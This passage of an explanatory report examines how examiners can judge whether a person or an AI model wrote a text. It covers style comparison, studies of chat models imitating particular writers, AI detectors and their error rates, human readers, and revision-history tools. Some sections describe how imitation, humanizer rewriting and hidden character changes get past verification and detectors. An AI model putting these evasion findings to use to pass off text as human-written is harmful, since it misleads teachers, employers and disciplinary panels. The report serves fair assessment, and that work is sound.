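The AUC was 0.96, so a random same-author pair was closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time. The two groups still overlapped, as some people's own reviews differed as much as reviews by different people. As a rough estimate, if the distances in each group followed a bell curve of the same width, about 11% of each group would fall on the wrong side of the best cut-off. A distance below the cut-off would then have a likelihood ratio of 89 ÷ 11, or about 8, in favour of the same author. This ratio is evidence about whether the named person or another reviewer wrote the text, not about whether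 a person or a model did.

A single cut-off also gives opposite verdicts for distances of 0.26 and 0.27, although they are almost the same evidence. Zeng and Nini avoid this by converting every score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The result is positive if it favours the same author, negative if it favours different authors, and close to zero if it barely favours either. A court or disciplinary panel can use this more easily than a yes or no.

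### Asking a model to write like someone

Gupta and Ishihara then tested whether chat models could write reviews that pass as a particular person's. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, whose reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. Each of six models received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a new one about a different kind of product. One prompt asked only for the same style, and a more detailed one listed features to imitate and forbade copying. With two sets of samples and two prompts for each reviewer, the six models wrote 2,400 reviews. A review passed if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

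| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, detailed prompt | Passed | Overlap of closest sentences, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 32.5% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2.5% | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0% | 0.28 |

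The reviews by every model except Gemini were about as far from the samples as a stranger's would be, or farther. By the rough estimate above, an unrelated person who wasn't trying to imitate the samples would pass about 11% of the time, and five of the six models passed less often than that.

Much of Gemini's success came from copying, as the last column shows. The overlap is the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the pair. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". These share 5 of 10 sequences, an overlap of 0.5. Gemini's closest sentences averaged 0.90 even when the prompt forbade copying, while the reviewers' closest sentences across their own reviews averaged 0.33. The other five models repeated the reviewers'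 phrases less than the reviewers themselves did. Some repetition is normal, since people have favourite phrases, but an examiner who finds a very close match should search the known samples for repeated sentences before accepting it.

Consistent writers were easier to imitate. The correlation between the spread of a reviewer's own reviews and the distance of the imitation was 0.66 for Gemini and weaker for the other models. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Because the researchers had picked the most consistent reviewers, ordinary people would probably be harder to imitate than the pass rates suggest. The cut-off was also lenient for these reviewers. A stricter one would be reasonable for someone whose reviews are typically 0.131 apart, and it would have rejected more of the imitations.

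Zeng and Nini got a similar result with an older model, GPT-4o, and more kinds of text. They had it rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, using four increasingly complex prompts, and tested the results with six verification methods. Whatever the prompt, the likelihood ratios mostly favoured the conclusion that the imitation and the person's own writing had different authors. This evidence was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. One neural method, AdHominem, often gave scores near zero, which are inconclusive.

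Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real writing by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest this is because the model varied its vocabulary too much. People repeat favourite words and constructions, and the imitations contained less repetition than the target authors' own texts in all three genres.

The results of Wang and colleagues look very different at first. They gave six models five samples of each author's writing and a summary of a real text by that author, then checked whether a trained verification program would attribute the models' versions to the same person. It accepted about 95 to 97% of the news articles and 96% of the emails, but only 50 to 66% of the forum posts and 17 to 21% of the blog posts. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

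But the program accepted about 93 to 94% of news articles and 85% of emails even when the models had seen no samples. A model can't imitate a style it hasn't seen, so the program must have been responding mostly to the shared content. These high pass rates are therefore poor evidence that models can imitate journalists and office workers. They suggest that a verification method should mask topic words, or at least be tested on texts by different people about the same subject.

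A model's imitation of a person can be farther from that person's writing than other people's writing is. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a mid-sized open model, Qwen 3 32B, imitate 50 bloggers. Measured on five posts at a time, the distance was 0.244 between a blogger's own posts, 0.374 between posts by different bloggers, and 0.49 to 0.52 between the imitations and the blogger they were meant to resemble (these distances are 1 minus the similarities Sawant reports). The samples did have some effect, because LUAR could identify which imitations shared a target, with an AUC of 0.918. The model adjusted its style for each blogger but still kept a style of its own. A second open model's imitations were also farther from the bloggers' posts than other bloggers' posts were.

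Newer and stronger models have narrowed this gap, at least on short texts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, some unaided and some by editing a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) then gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one unaided text by each person, had them write new ones, and measured the distance between these and a second unaided text that the models hadn't seen. The average distance was 0.351 for GPT-5.5 and 0.357 for Opus 4.7, compared with 0.299 between two genuine texts by the same person. The o4-mini drafts, written without a sample of the person's writing, were at 0.502.

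This is the best evidence that prompting alone can bring a model close to an ordinary person's style, but it doesn't give a pass rate because it consists of averages over 324 tasks. The new texts were also only about 150 words long. At that length even genuine texts by one person differ fairly widely in style, so a model has less of a gap to close. All six models in Gupta and Ishihara's test date from late 2025, so an examiner shouldn't assume that newer ones fail as often.

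### Training a model on one author

A model trained further on one person's writing (fine-tuned) can imitate that person much better than one that is only prompted. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three chat models were prompted to do the same, using samples and a description of the style. For 30 of these authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the author's complete works.

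*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports from the same experiment that expert readers preferred the human imitations in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted. After the extra training, they preferred the models' excerpts in 62% of cases. When readers judged only which excerpt was more faithful to the author's style, the estimated chance that they would choose the trained models' excerpt was 74% for experts and 80% for general readers. AI detectors missed nearly all of the trained models' excerpts.

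A prompt does not change the model. The model can infer from a few samples that someone writes short, chatty sentences, but its word choices still reflect tendencies from training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) links part of the recognisable AI style to post-training. Fine-tuning on the person's writing changes those tendencies directly. The model predicts the author's next word, and each wrong prediction leads to a slight adjustment, even for words like "of" and "which" that no description of a style would mention.

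*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such training does pick up personal habits. The researchers trained a separate model on the work of each of several authors, including Jane Austen and L. Frank Baum, and tested the models on passages they hadn't seen. Each model predicted its own author better than it predicted the others. When two authors wrote alike, as Baum and Thompson did, each one's model was also fairly good at predicting the other. The technique could therefore be used to check whether a person wrote a text, if they have written enough to train a model on.

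The experiments also measured different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues had readers compare a model's imitation with another person's, so their result shows that a trained model can imitate Atwood better than a talented student can, but not that the imitation would pass as Atwood's in a verification test. The imitated writers were also famous stylists with whole books to train on, and few students or job applicants have written that much.

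Fine-tuning doesn't always recover a style, either. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) trained four models on 414 paragraphs from one scientist's papers to turn AI-edited text back into that person's style. AI judges found the rewritten text less machine-like, but it was hardly any closer to the scientist's own writing. A program trained to tell the scientist's paragraphs from AI versions gave the rewritten text a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's, which is close to even odds. The models were small, and some of the papers had co-authors, so the training text may have mixed several people's habits.

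It is therefore still uncertain how well verification works against a determined imitator. Zeng and Nini did not test fine-tuning. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which more strategic attacks on verification systems succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

### How the comparison misleads

Short samples are the most common problem. Sawant found that LUAR had an AUC of only 0.76 when comparing single blog posts, which averaged about 200 words, but 0.96 when comparing five at a time. One discussion post or cover letter is therefore weak evidence even with a good method.

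Text length also changes the distances, so an examiner can't use a cut-off from another study. When Sawant compared one new post with five known ones, genuine posts by the same blogger typically had a distance of about 0.42. The cut-off of 0.265 that worked for 700-word reviews would have rejected most of these posts as someone else's work.

A change of genre can have the same effect. In the analysis by Dentella and colleagues, "not", "that" and "this" were more typical of people's college essays, while "the", "of" and "from" were more typical of people's Wikipedia entries. An examiner who compares a student's lab report with their personal essays may therefore be measuring a difference in genre.

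Another weakness of trained embeddings is that they may work less well on genres unlike their training text. In Zeng and Nini's test on office emails, LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations 69% more often than it rejected emails by other people. Since no rejection rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the other people's emails and wrongly accepted at least 41%. A version of the same embedding separated Amazon reviewers very well, so a good result on reviews doesn't carry over to emails, and somebody has to test the method on emails before it is used on them.

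Editing is harder to spot than a change of genre. A copy-editor may impose a publisher's rules on commas, spelling and "which", and a grammar tool may remove the habits an examiner wants to compare. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three models edit 1,000 human texts in ways that ranged from correcting grammar to adding detail, and analysed 273,420 edited versions. Lexical density, the share of words that carry content, changed most. Function words make up the rest, so editing can move a text away from the writer's usual profile even when the writer composed every paragraph. Shan and colleagues didn't run a verification test, so the size of this effect is unknown.

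The known samples may not show how the person writes unaided. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, people edited o4-mini's drafts until they were satisfied. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style, but the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the person's unaided writing. The edited texts also resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled the person's unaided writing. Most participants didn't notice this and rated the edited texts as equally representative of their style. Someone who honestly says that all the samples are in their own voice may therefore be wrong.

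Contaminated samples can produce errors in both directions. If a student's earlier essays began as a model's drafts, an essay the student writes alone may look like a stranger's, and one written by the same model may look like the student's. This effect could be strong, since Sawant found that texts in which one model imitated different bloggers were only 0.142 apart, closer than a blogger's own posts. The safest samples date from before the person had access to a chat model, or come from supervised writing. Old samples may be less representative, though, because a student's style may change a good deal between 16 and 20.

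### What an unusual style does and doesn't imply

A large distance shows that the text is unlike the person's known writing, but not that a model wrote it. The distance would also be large if a friend or ghostwriter wrote the text, and it might be large if the named person wrote it in a different genre or it was heavily edited.

For product reviews, exceeding the cut-off barely helps an examiner choose between these explanations. By the rough estimate above, a review by an unrelated person would exceed it about 89% of the time, and reviews by Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it 97.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the model is therefore only 1.1 (97.5 divided by 89), which is almost no evidence. Exceeding the cut-off is much stronger evidence that the named person didn't write the review in their usual way, since their own reviews would exceed it only about 11% of the time. An examiner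 can therefore report with fair confidence that a review is not in the person's usual style, but the test doesn't support the further claim that AI wrote it.

The exact distance may be slightly more informative than the cut-off. Several of the models in Gupta and Ishihara's test produced text that was farther from the samples than strangers' writing typically is, and Zeng and Nini suspect that some verification methods react to machine-like writing in general. But a short text or a different genre can also produce a very large distance, so it can't replace a test designed to separate people from models. In a separate test of this kind, Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to sort reviews into seven groups, one for people and one for each model. It classified more than 95% of the human reviews correctly. Gemini's reviews were the hardest to classify, and the program most often mistook them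 for human ones.

A close match is also limited evidence, because it may come from copied sentences or from samples that the same model helped to write. Even a genuine match concerns only the wording, not the source of the ideas. In a report, the examiner can state which samples they used, how long they were, which habits differ and how often the method fails on similar texts. If the student produces a lab report from last year with the same habits as the disputed text, the examiner can add it to the samples and measure again.

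## Using an AI detector or an experienced reader

Comparing styles requires known samples of a person's writing, which an employer reading a stranger's cover letter doesn't have. An AI detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it, doesn't need samples, and neither does a reader who has seen a lot of model-written prose. The best detectors and readers are very accurate on text that a chat model wrote in answer to a plain request. Other detectors and most readers do much worse, so an examiner needs to know the error rates of the particular detector or reader.

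### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable the words are. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes one that runs a text through Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words. The same measurement is easier to follow as surprise, counted in bits:

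average surprise = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, *p*₂ is the probability of the second word given the first, and so on for all *n* words. Chat models mostly produce words to which language models assign high probability, so a low average suggests that a model wrote the text.

A typo raises the average surprise of a text's words. Suppose, with invented figures, that the words in the message "Thanks for your help" have probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their surprises are 3, 1, 2 and 2 bits, which average 2. If the writer types "hepl", which might have a probability of 1 in 16,384, the surprise of the last word rises to 14 bits and the average to 5. That could change a detector's verdict on a four-word message. In a 500-word essay, the same 12 extra bits would raise the average by only 0.024 bits.

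Predictability also depends on the topic, because writing about an unusual subject requires rare words. Binoculars, a well-known open detector, allows for this by comparing the results of two related models, so that a text doesn't look human merely because its subject is unusual.

Another approach is to train a classifier on texts whose origin is known. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero explain how their company, Pangram Labs, does this. They collected human texts from before 2022 and had chat models write a counterpart to each one, on the same topic and at about the same length, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising topics. They trained a language model with about 12 billion parameters to tell the two kinds apart. They then ran it on a large collection of human writing, picked out the texts it wrongly flagged as AI, and trained it again on those texts and new AI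 counterparts. The effect of a typo on a classifier like this depends on how often typos appeared in each kind of training text.

It isn't always clear which approach a commercial detector uses. Epoch AI, a research group, says GPTZero relies on how surprising the words are and how much that varies through the text, while the paper on peer reviews describes it as a trained classifier.

A more recent idea is to learn only what model text looks like and treat everything else as human. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Texts Are Outliers* that human writing is too varied for any training collection to represent it. When they turned texts into lists of numbers and measured the distances between them, model texts were 0.30 apart on average and human texts 0.47. One version of their detector finds the centre of the model texts, learns to place such texts close to it, and classifies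 anything far away as human. On one benchmark it had an AUC of 0.983, but with a cut-off that got 95% of one kind of text right, it got 8.9% of the other kind wrong, which is far too many for a disciplinary case. The approach also seems risky for people who write conventional prose, since their texts may be closer to the centre than most.

### What happens when mistakes are added

Researchers usually test a detector's robustness by altering machine-written texts and comparing them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both, because people's texts also pass through grammar checkers and formatting software. They tested nine open detectors on 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents from each of two public collections. For each detector, they used half of the human documents to set a cut-off that flagged 1% of unaltered human text,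 and checked it on the other half.

One alteration was to misspell about 1 word in 100, close to the rate Kleinberg and colleagues found in people's relationship advice. With the misspellings added, the detectors still flagged only 0 to 1% of human documents. The share of machine documents they caught fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, and for Binoculars it fell from 74% to 72%. Typos at this rate therefore do little to hide a model's text, and an innocent writer can't expect them to give much protection against being flagged.

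Other alterations had far larger effects. One was invisible on the page but changed the characters that the software read. When Shill and Nandi applied it only to machine texts, the AUC of the simplest predictability detector rose from 0.75 to almost 1.00, which looked like an improvement. When they applied it to human texts as well, the AUC was 0.58, because the human texts had moved even further towards the machine end of the scale. At the cut-off meant to flag 1% of human texts, the detector flagged 98% of the altered ones and Binoculars flagged 62%. In the second collection, two detectors flagged all 1,440 altered human documents.

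The test probably made many more hidden changes to the text than ordinary copying and pasting would, so these figures show the danger of badly prepared text more than the everyday risk. Cleaning the text first brought the simplest detector's false-positive rate back down from 98% to 1%. An examiner should check that the software cleans text before analysing it.

The results for ordinary editing are more worrying. The nine detectors flagged between 5% and 14% of the human documents after a model had polished them. RADAR flagged 37% of human documents that software had translated into another language and back, although the other eight detectors flagged 1% or fewer.

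Shill and Nandi also conclude that false accusations concentrate in short texts such as chat messages and exam answers. When they cut documents to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of the human ones. Their conclusion depends heavily on this detector. Binoculars was stable at every length, and Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of short human texts, though the share of machine texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%. The study used only English documents from 2024 and didn't include commercial detectors. Chicago Booth reports that, in a separate test, three commercial detectors also lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

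### How often commercial detectors are wrong

Detector makers advertise almost perfect results. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI text, and GPTZero claims 99.76% average accuracy with a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Independent tests support much of this for human text and for AI text generated from plain prompts.

The test that Chicago Booth describes comes from Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four models write matching ones. Across every combination of model and genre, Pangram's AUC was at least 0.998 and GPTZero's at least 0.96. An open detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, sometimes worse than guessing. The Becker Friedman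 Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the same study, reports that open-source software misclassified up to 78% of human text. A free detector may be closer to this software than to Pangram.

Epoch AI tested newer versions, from June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. Ninety-nine bloggers, fiction writers and scientists wrote the human passages before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, some from a short request and some by imitating one of the 99 authors.

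| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human-written passages as AI. Sixteen of them were fiction, and those 16 made up a tenth of the human fiction in the test. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, and each detector missed 24% to 29% of them.

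Even with no false positives in 495 passages, the true rate could be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would flag none of 495 independent passages about one time in 20. These passages were not fully independent, because each author supplied five. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts it took from RAID, a public benchmark. But Masrour and colleagues say they trained a Pangram detector on part of RAID, so this test may have been easier for Pangram than it looks.

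*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.11%). It also missed many abstracts that a model had rewritten, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. The study counted an abstract as missed only if Pangram called it fully human.

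A flag from this detector is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result. In the health sciences, it flagged 54.8% of abstracts rewritten by a model and 0.02% of human ones, so a flag was about 2,700 times more probable for a rewritten abstract. Even if the false positive rate were at the top of its confidence interval, the ratio would be about 500. A clean result was only about 2.2 times more probable for a human abstract than for a rewritten one (99.98 ÷ 45.2). A flag is evidence only about the abstract's wording, not about the research behind it.

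A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as AI use. GPTZero and Pangram can both label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very low false-positive rates for the "AI" label. The rates were much higher when "mixed" counted as AI use. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting lower-confidence verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. An admissions office that treats every "mixed" result as cheating can't rely on the low rate for the "AI" label.

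### Second-language writers

The best-known objection to detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* (Rodriguez Louro, 2026) describes the 2023 Stanford study behind this concern, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English test for foreign university applicants. This is probably because learners rely on common words and simple constructions, which are easy to predict with a language model. Learners also make many mistakes, but these evidently didn't keep their essays from being flagged.

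This finding describes detectors from 2023, so it shouldn't be quoted as the error rate of current ones. Masrour and colleagues drew their test essays from seven collections of student writing, in which learners of English wrote about 39% of the essays. The false-positive rate was 0.27% for Pangram's basic detector, 1.47% for GPTZero, 5.40% for Binoculars and 51.87% for RADAR. The paper doesn't give separate rates for learners. If learners wrote 39% of the tested essays, then in the worst case, where every false positive was a learner's essay, their rate would be about 0.7% (0.27 ÷ 0.39) for Pangram and about 3.8% for GPTZero.

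Both figures are far below 61%, but Pangram's own staff ran the test, and an upper limit doesn't show whether the detector is equally accurate for learners and native speakers. The same calculation gives about 14% for Binoculars, so some open detectors could still have a large bias. A school with many international students could find out whether its own detector is biased by testing it on essays those students wrote under supervision.

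### Detectors trained on rewritten text

Rewriting can defeat many detectors. A humanizer is a tool that rewrites model text to read as if a person wrote it, and some detector makers now train their detectors on humanized text. Masrour and colleagues added a small amount of humanized text to their basic detector's training data. This included human essays that had gone through the same tools, which they still labelled as human.

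Retraining raised the share of humanized AI essays that the detector caught at its default cut-off from 73% to 97%. It also raised the false-positive rate from 0.27% to 3.40%, or from about 1 human essay in 370 to 1 in 29. Much of the apparent improvement came from flagging more essays overall. When the researchers set both versions to flag 5% of human essays, the basic version caught 95.7% of the humanized essays and the retrained version caught 98.3%. At the same setting, GPTZero caught 60% and Binoculars 28%. The extra training helped a little, but a school that used the retrained detector at its default setting would wrongly flag about 12 times as many students as with the basic version.

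### How well people can tell

Most people can't reliably recognise model text. In six 2023 experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, 4,600 participants judged personal profiles, such as job applications and dating profiles, and were right 50 to 52% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2023 study found some features of the texts that helped to predict their origin, but that people also relied on features that didn't.

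Professional experience often does little to help readers recognise AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. A lecturer with those rates would wrongly suspect 36 of every 100 honest students.

A larger recent study is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants, who rated on a slider how likely it was that a person had written each text. The average ratings for human and machine texts were almost the same. But models wrote about 98% of the texts, so perhaps 50 judgments were of human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The models were also old, and the newest was GPT-4o. The paper's figures also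 conflict. It reports that every participant judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgments.

Feedback can help people tell human writing from AI writing. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. Without it, people made the most errors when they felt surest, and were then right less than half the time. A teacher who has never checked such judgments against known answers therefore has little reason to trust a feeling of certainty about an essay.

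The strongest results come from people who use chat models for writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, had people judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. Half were written by people and half by models, under the same titles. Four people who rarely or never used chat models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. Five freelancers who often used them for writing or editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. These five then judged 300 articles, including some that a model had rewritten to look human. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, an AI article they judged to be human.

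The individual readers were much less consistent than their combined vote. One wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in one batch as AI-written. Another caught only 5 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none in the batch where the model's articles had been rewritten, because they relied too much on signs of informality. Voting worked because the readers judged separately and made different errors. A school that relies on one experienced colleague can't assume that person will be as accurate as the five voting together.

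It is also unclear how far experience with chat models explains the result. Milička and colleagues found no significant link between how often people used AI and how well they did. But their Czech passages were much shorter than the texts in Russell and colleagues' study. Their survey also asked about AI use in general, while Russell and colleagues selected people who worked on model-written prose. Only nine people took part in Russell's study, so it shows that some readers can be very accurate but not how common such readers are.

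### The reasons readers give

Many readers look for mistakes when judging whether a person wrote a text. Participants in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) tended to count spelling and grammar mistakes, and the pronoun "I", as evidence of a human writer. In *It's Giving AI*, Velasquez and Teston (2026) asked 76 readers, most of them university staff and students, to explain how they judged whether a person had written research abstracts. The readers most often cited grammar and sentence structure. One took a dangling modifier as a sign of a human writer. When the abstracts contained no mistakes, some groups seemed unsure how to proceed.

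Of the 61 online participants, 40 correctly identified which of two abstracts was by a person and which was by a model. About 30 would have done so by guessing. The other 15 participants worked in small groups on three abstracts, one by a person, one by a model and one by both. Only one of the six groups got all three right. Four participants had the right answers at first, but three of them deferred to the rest of their group. This suggests that readers should write down their verdicts before they discuss a text.

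Russell's accurate readers knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models, but they relied mainly on words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on formulaic structure, such as vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and often flagged human articles merely for a neutral tone.

### Why the signs go out of date

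Word lists work only while models keep the same habits. One of Russell's five readers, who relied heavily on overused words to spot AI text and had never used Claude, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but 80% of Claude's. The em dash has the same weakness as a sign of AI writing. In a comparison that Rodriguez Louro describes, ChatGPT used eight in 573 words, while Gemini and Meta AI used none. Once readers start to mock such a habit, developers have a reason to train their models out of it.

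Vocabulary in published research shows how quickly a sign can become less useful. *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025) found that use of "delve" rose by 1,500% between 2022 and 2024 across six databases of papers. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of 'flowery language' in journal abstracts* reports an estimate, based on such changes in vocabulary, that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024's abstracts.

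"Delve" has since become rare again. TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reports that Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist, studied 18,989 abstracts and found the word in 2.75% of those from 2024 but only 0.12% of those from 2026, for which the data are incomplete. Newer models may use it less, or authors may have learned to delete it. Other words associated with AI have stayed common. In computational linguistics, the full set that Mıhcı tracked rose from 1.9 to 14.0 uses per 10,000 words after late 2022, while in mathematics it hardly changed. Mıhcı founded a company that sells a humanizer, and so has a commercial interest in claiming that detection is failing, but others can easily check the rise and fall of a single word.

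Human writing may be changing too. Rodriguez Louro cites a study of more than 880,000 Reddit posts, news articles and academic texts, in which style varied less as language models spread. Some of those texts were probably written or edited by models, so the study doesn't prove that people have absorbed the models' habits. If they have, the writing of a student who picked up "intricate" from recent papers could look more like a model's than a student's writing did in 2021.

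Researchers usually take their human texts from before ChatGPT to be sure that people wrote them, as Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas did. The resulting false-positive rates apply to writing from that time, and the rates for people writing in 2026 could be higher. Detectors also change, sometimes without notice. Pangram's miss rate on rewritten abstracts depended strongly on which version of a model rewrote them. An examiner who reports a detector's result should therefore give the detector's version and the date, and test the detector on recent essays from supervised exams.

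## Examining the revision record

AI detectors and style comparisons work from the finished text, while a revision record shows how the text was written. It may show, for example, that an essay grew over three evenings, or that it appeared all at once on the night of the deadline. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a writing platform that keeps such a record, treats a document as authentic if its history matches its author's claims about who wrote what and with which tools. By this test, a large paste counts against a student who claimed to have typed every word, but not against one who declared it.

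### What the records contain

The least detailed record is a series of saved versions, such as the version history in Google Docs. It shows how the document looked at various moments, but not always what happened in between. If 600 words appear between two versions saved 40 minutes apart, the writer could have typed or pasted them.

Replay tools log additions and deletions and play the document back from the beginning, usually marking where the writer pasted something. A keystroke log adds exact timing. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) used a program that recorded when each key was pressed and released, where the cursor was, and what changed in the text.

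All these records cover only what happens in the document, so none of them shows whether the writer was looking at handwritten notes or at a chat model's answer on a phone.

### Grammarly Authorship and Turnitin Clarity

Grammarly makes a replay tool called Authorship for writers who want to prove that they did the work. Grammarly's *About Authorship* explains that in Google Docs and Microsoft Word, the tool stays off until the writer starts it. It then labels text by origin, separating text typed in the document from text pasted from a website, an AI tool or an unknown source, and from typed text that the writer later had Grammarly's AI rephrase. The tool needs access to the computer's clipboard to trace pasted text to its source.

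Grammarly's report gives the shares of typed and pasted text, the time spent and the number of writing sessions. It also contains the full text, coloured by source, and a replay of the typing and editing. The writer decides whether anyone else sees the report.

Several of Authorship's gaps can make honest work look unexplained. The tool stores its data on one device, so if a student starts an essay on a laptop and continues on a library computer, the report labels the laptop text "Unknown". In Google Docs, it can't identify text copied from a desktop program. In Word, the history may become unreliable after 20 pages. Grammarly also warns that the tool may miss very fast typing, and that deleting Google Docs browsing data also deletes the record. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) criticized how the report displayed some AI text, and Grammarly replied that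 it was changing this.

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to schools and universities, built Clarity for teachers and offers it as a paid add-on. Students write in Clarity's browser-based editor. They must work online for it to track their writing, according to HKU's *Student Writing Assignments in Turnitin Clarity*. Instructors can replay the drafting and read any conversation with the optional AI assistant. According to Turnitin, students see the report on their own work only if the instructor allows it.

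Clarity flags a document if pasted words make up more than 50% of the final text, or more than 40% of all the words added during writing. A document can get one of these flags without the other. Suppose a student pastes in 600 words of notes, types 700 words and deletes 500 words of the notes. Pasted words make up only 100 of the 800 words in the final text, or 12.5%, but 600 of the 1,300 words added, or 46%, so the document gets only the second flag. Clarity also has flags for documents that took much less time to write than the rest of the class's and for documents with few changes.

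Turnitin counts only active work as writing time, so it leaves out an hour that a student spends thinking and scrolling. It doesn't count text moved within the document as a paste. If a school hasn't bought Turnitin's AI detection, a paste from an outside chat model shows "no source detected", as a paste from the student's own notes normally would. Even with detection, Clarity gives an AI result only for pasted blocks of 300 words or more.

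Neither company's guide gives an error rate for these labels and flags. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried Clarity for two terms in 2026, but UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity* says the findings are not yet available. Process Feedback's *How to Identify AI-Assisted Writing Patterns*, the guide to another replay tool, is more explicit about the limits. It says it is unusual for a 500-word essay to show only two or three minutes of editing, but notes that the writer may have prepared the text elsewhere.

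### What composition looks like

Writing researchers studied keystrokes well before chat models became common. Crossley and colleagues use an account in which a writer proposes an idea, puts it into words, types the words and evaluates the result. These activities overlap and interrupt one another, so the keystroke log contains pauses, deletions and returns to earlier passages.

Text arrives in bursts, each of which ends when the writer pauses or revises something. Researchers usually count a pause of two seconds or more as the end of a burst, because shorter gaps often reflect slow typing, while longer ones tend to reflect planning. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) puts typical planning pauses at one to five seconds and the gap between keys within a burst at 100 to 200 milliseconds. A student might type "The treaty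 failed because" in four seconds, stop for five, add "neither side could pay for it", and then go back to change "failed" to "collapsed".

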